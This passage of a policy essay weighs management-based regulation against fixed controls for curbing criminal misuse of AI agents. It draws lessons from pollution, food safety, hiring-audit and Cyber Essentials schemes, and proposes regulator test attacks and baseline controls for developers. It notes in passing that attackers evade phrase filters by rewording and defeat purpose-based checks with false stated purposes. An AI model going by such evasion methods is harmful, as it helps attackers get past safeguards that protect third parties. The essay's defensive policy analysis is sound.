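| Scheme | Result | Evidence | Can the source of harm adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution plans in 14 US states | Larger falls in toxic releases | Pounds of chemicals reported by plants | No |
| Food safety plans (HACCP) | Fewer foodborne illnesses | Illness data | Very little |
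| Local Law 144 | Few published audits; effect on discrimination unknown | Searches of employers' websites; state audit | Employers can avoid the duty |
| Nimrod safety case | Missed the fatal risk | Inquiry after the crash | No |
| Eticas's 13 assessments | Fixable risks in every system; later harm not measured | The assessors' own account | Hijackers can |
| Cyber Essentials | 80 percent fewer insurance claims | Claims data, without random assignment | Yes |

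In the schemes with better results, harm could be measured without relying on a company's written plan, for example by counting pounds of solvent, cases of food poisoning or insurance claims. AI misuse has no equivalent count, because nobody knows how many attacks go undetected. A regulator could use substitutes, such as how many days a stolen key keeps working or what share of simulated attacks a provider detects.

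The companies could also reduce the harm, and sometimes gained from doing so. A factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it, and a certified supplier can bid for more contracts. In New York, by contrast, an employer that looked for bias risked a lawsuit, and the developers whom Eticas assessed gained almost nothing by following its advice. An AI developer's incentives fall between these cases. Criminals who use stolen keys cost it money and embarrass it, but a paying customer who uses its model to attack other people brings in revenue until someone discovers the misuse.

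Coglianese and Crum propose closer supervision to deal with empty plans. They would allow outside audits and let regulators impose stricter conditions on companies with a poor record, including a requirement that the regulator approve the plan. The Nimrod and New York cases suggest this helps only if the auditors look beyond the documents. In New York, the Comptroller's test calls took far less expertise than reading audits and exposed a failure that no published audit could have shown.

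The AI Office could run an equivalent test on a provider. Its staff could open an ordinary customer account, direct an agent to attack a network the Office had built, and time the provider's response. A provider with an excellent Model Report might still take three weeks to react. The test would need careful legal preparation and would cover only one style of attack, but a provider could not pass it by writing a better report.

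### Attackers who change their methods

A plan that works as well as the pollution plans did may achieve less against attackers, because they look for ways around safeguards. A factory repairing a leaking valve doesn't face that problem.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a month with AI agents: 50 through their own accounts with one developer, 30 with stolen keys and 20 with open models. The developer starts checking its customers' identities and blocks 40 of the 50 attacks through those accounts. If all the blocked attackers gave up, the total would fall to 60. If half of them switched to stolen keys or open models, it would fall only to 80, but the developer would record 40 blocked attacks in both cases. The recorded cases suggest that many attackers have alternatives, although switching takes time and may leave them with a weaker model.

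Coglianese and Crum do not address this problem directly. They distinguish between a company with harmful goals, a company with good goals but a badly trained system, and a system that acts against its instructions. A customer who uses a well-behaved system to commit a crime fits none of these cases neatly. They list chemical plant security, where the dangers include deliberate attack, among the fields that already use management-based rules, but the studies they cite on the results of such rules concern pollution and food.

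Even so, attackers' ability to adapt also supports one argument for these duties. Criminals can study a fixed list of rules and find ways around it, while a company that must keep revising its plan can respond to new methods. A law that had listed the required safeguards in 2024, for example, would probably not have covered programs that coordinate several agents.

Cyber Essentials shows that fixed controls can still work against people who know about them. The British government publishes the requirements, but criminals gain little from reading them, because knowing that a company has installed its security updates does not reopen the weaknesses those updates closed. The scheme targets common attacks by people using widely available tools, which is mostly what the NCSC saw in autumn 2026.

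Some of the benefit may come from attacks shifting to other organisations. An attacker who scans thousands of organisations can skip a secure one and move on to the next. Insurance data can show that certified organisations suffer less harm, but not whether others suffer more as a result. This shift matters less as more organisations adopt the controls, because attackers then have fewer easy targets.

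The lesson applies most directly to exposed targets, the condition that AI laws address least. Requiring hospitals and water utilities to put basic security controls in place and have them verified would protect them against attackers using any AI model, including open models that no provider supervises. These controls would not have stopped the attackers who found previously unknown flaws, and some organisations run old equipment that they cannot easily update.

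AI developers could have a similar list. It might require them to shut off a key within an hour of a report that it was stolen, limit how much a new account can do at once, and detect a standard set of simulated attacks. These controls would keep some of their value even if criminals knew about them, unlike a filter that blocks particular phrases, which attackers could avoid by using different ones. Safeguards that depend on the customer's stated purpose are also weak, because attackers can give a false one, as the spies did in 2025.

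Regulators would still need the broader duty to assess risks alongside such a list, because somebody would have to notice when a simulated attack no longer resembled what criminals were doing, and update it. A yearly certificate would be too slow to keep up with releases like ARTEX. But the 22 or so organisations that had a certified security management system but incomplete basic controls are a reason not to rely on planning alone. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators can combine the two approaches. Combining them would suit misuse well, because some attack methods are familiar enough to write rules about and others have yet to appear.
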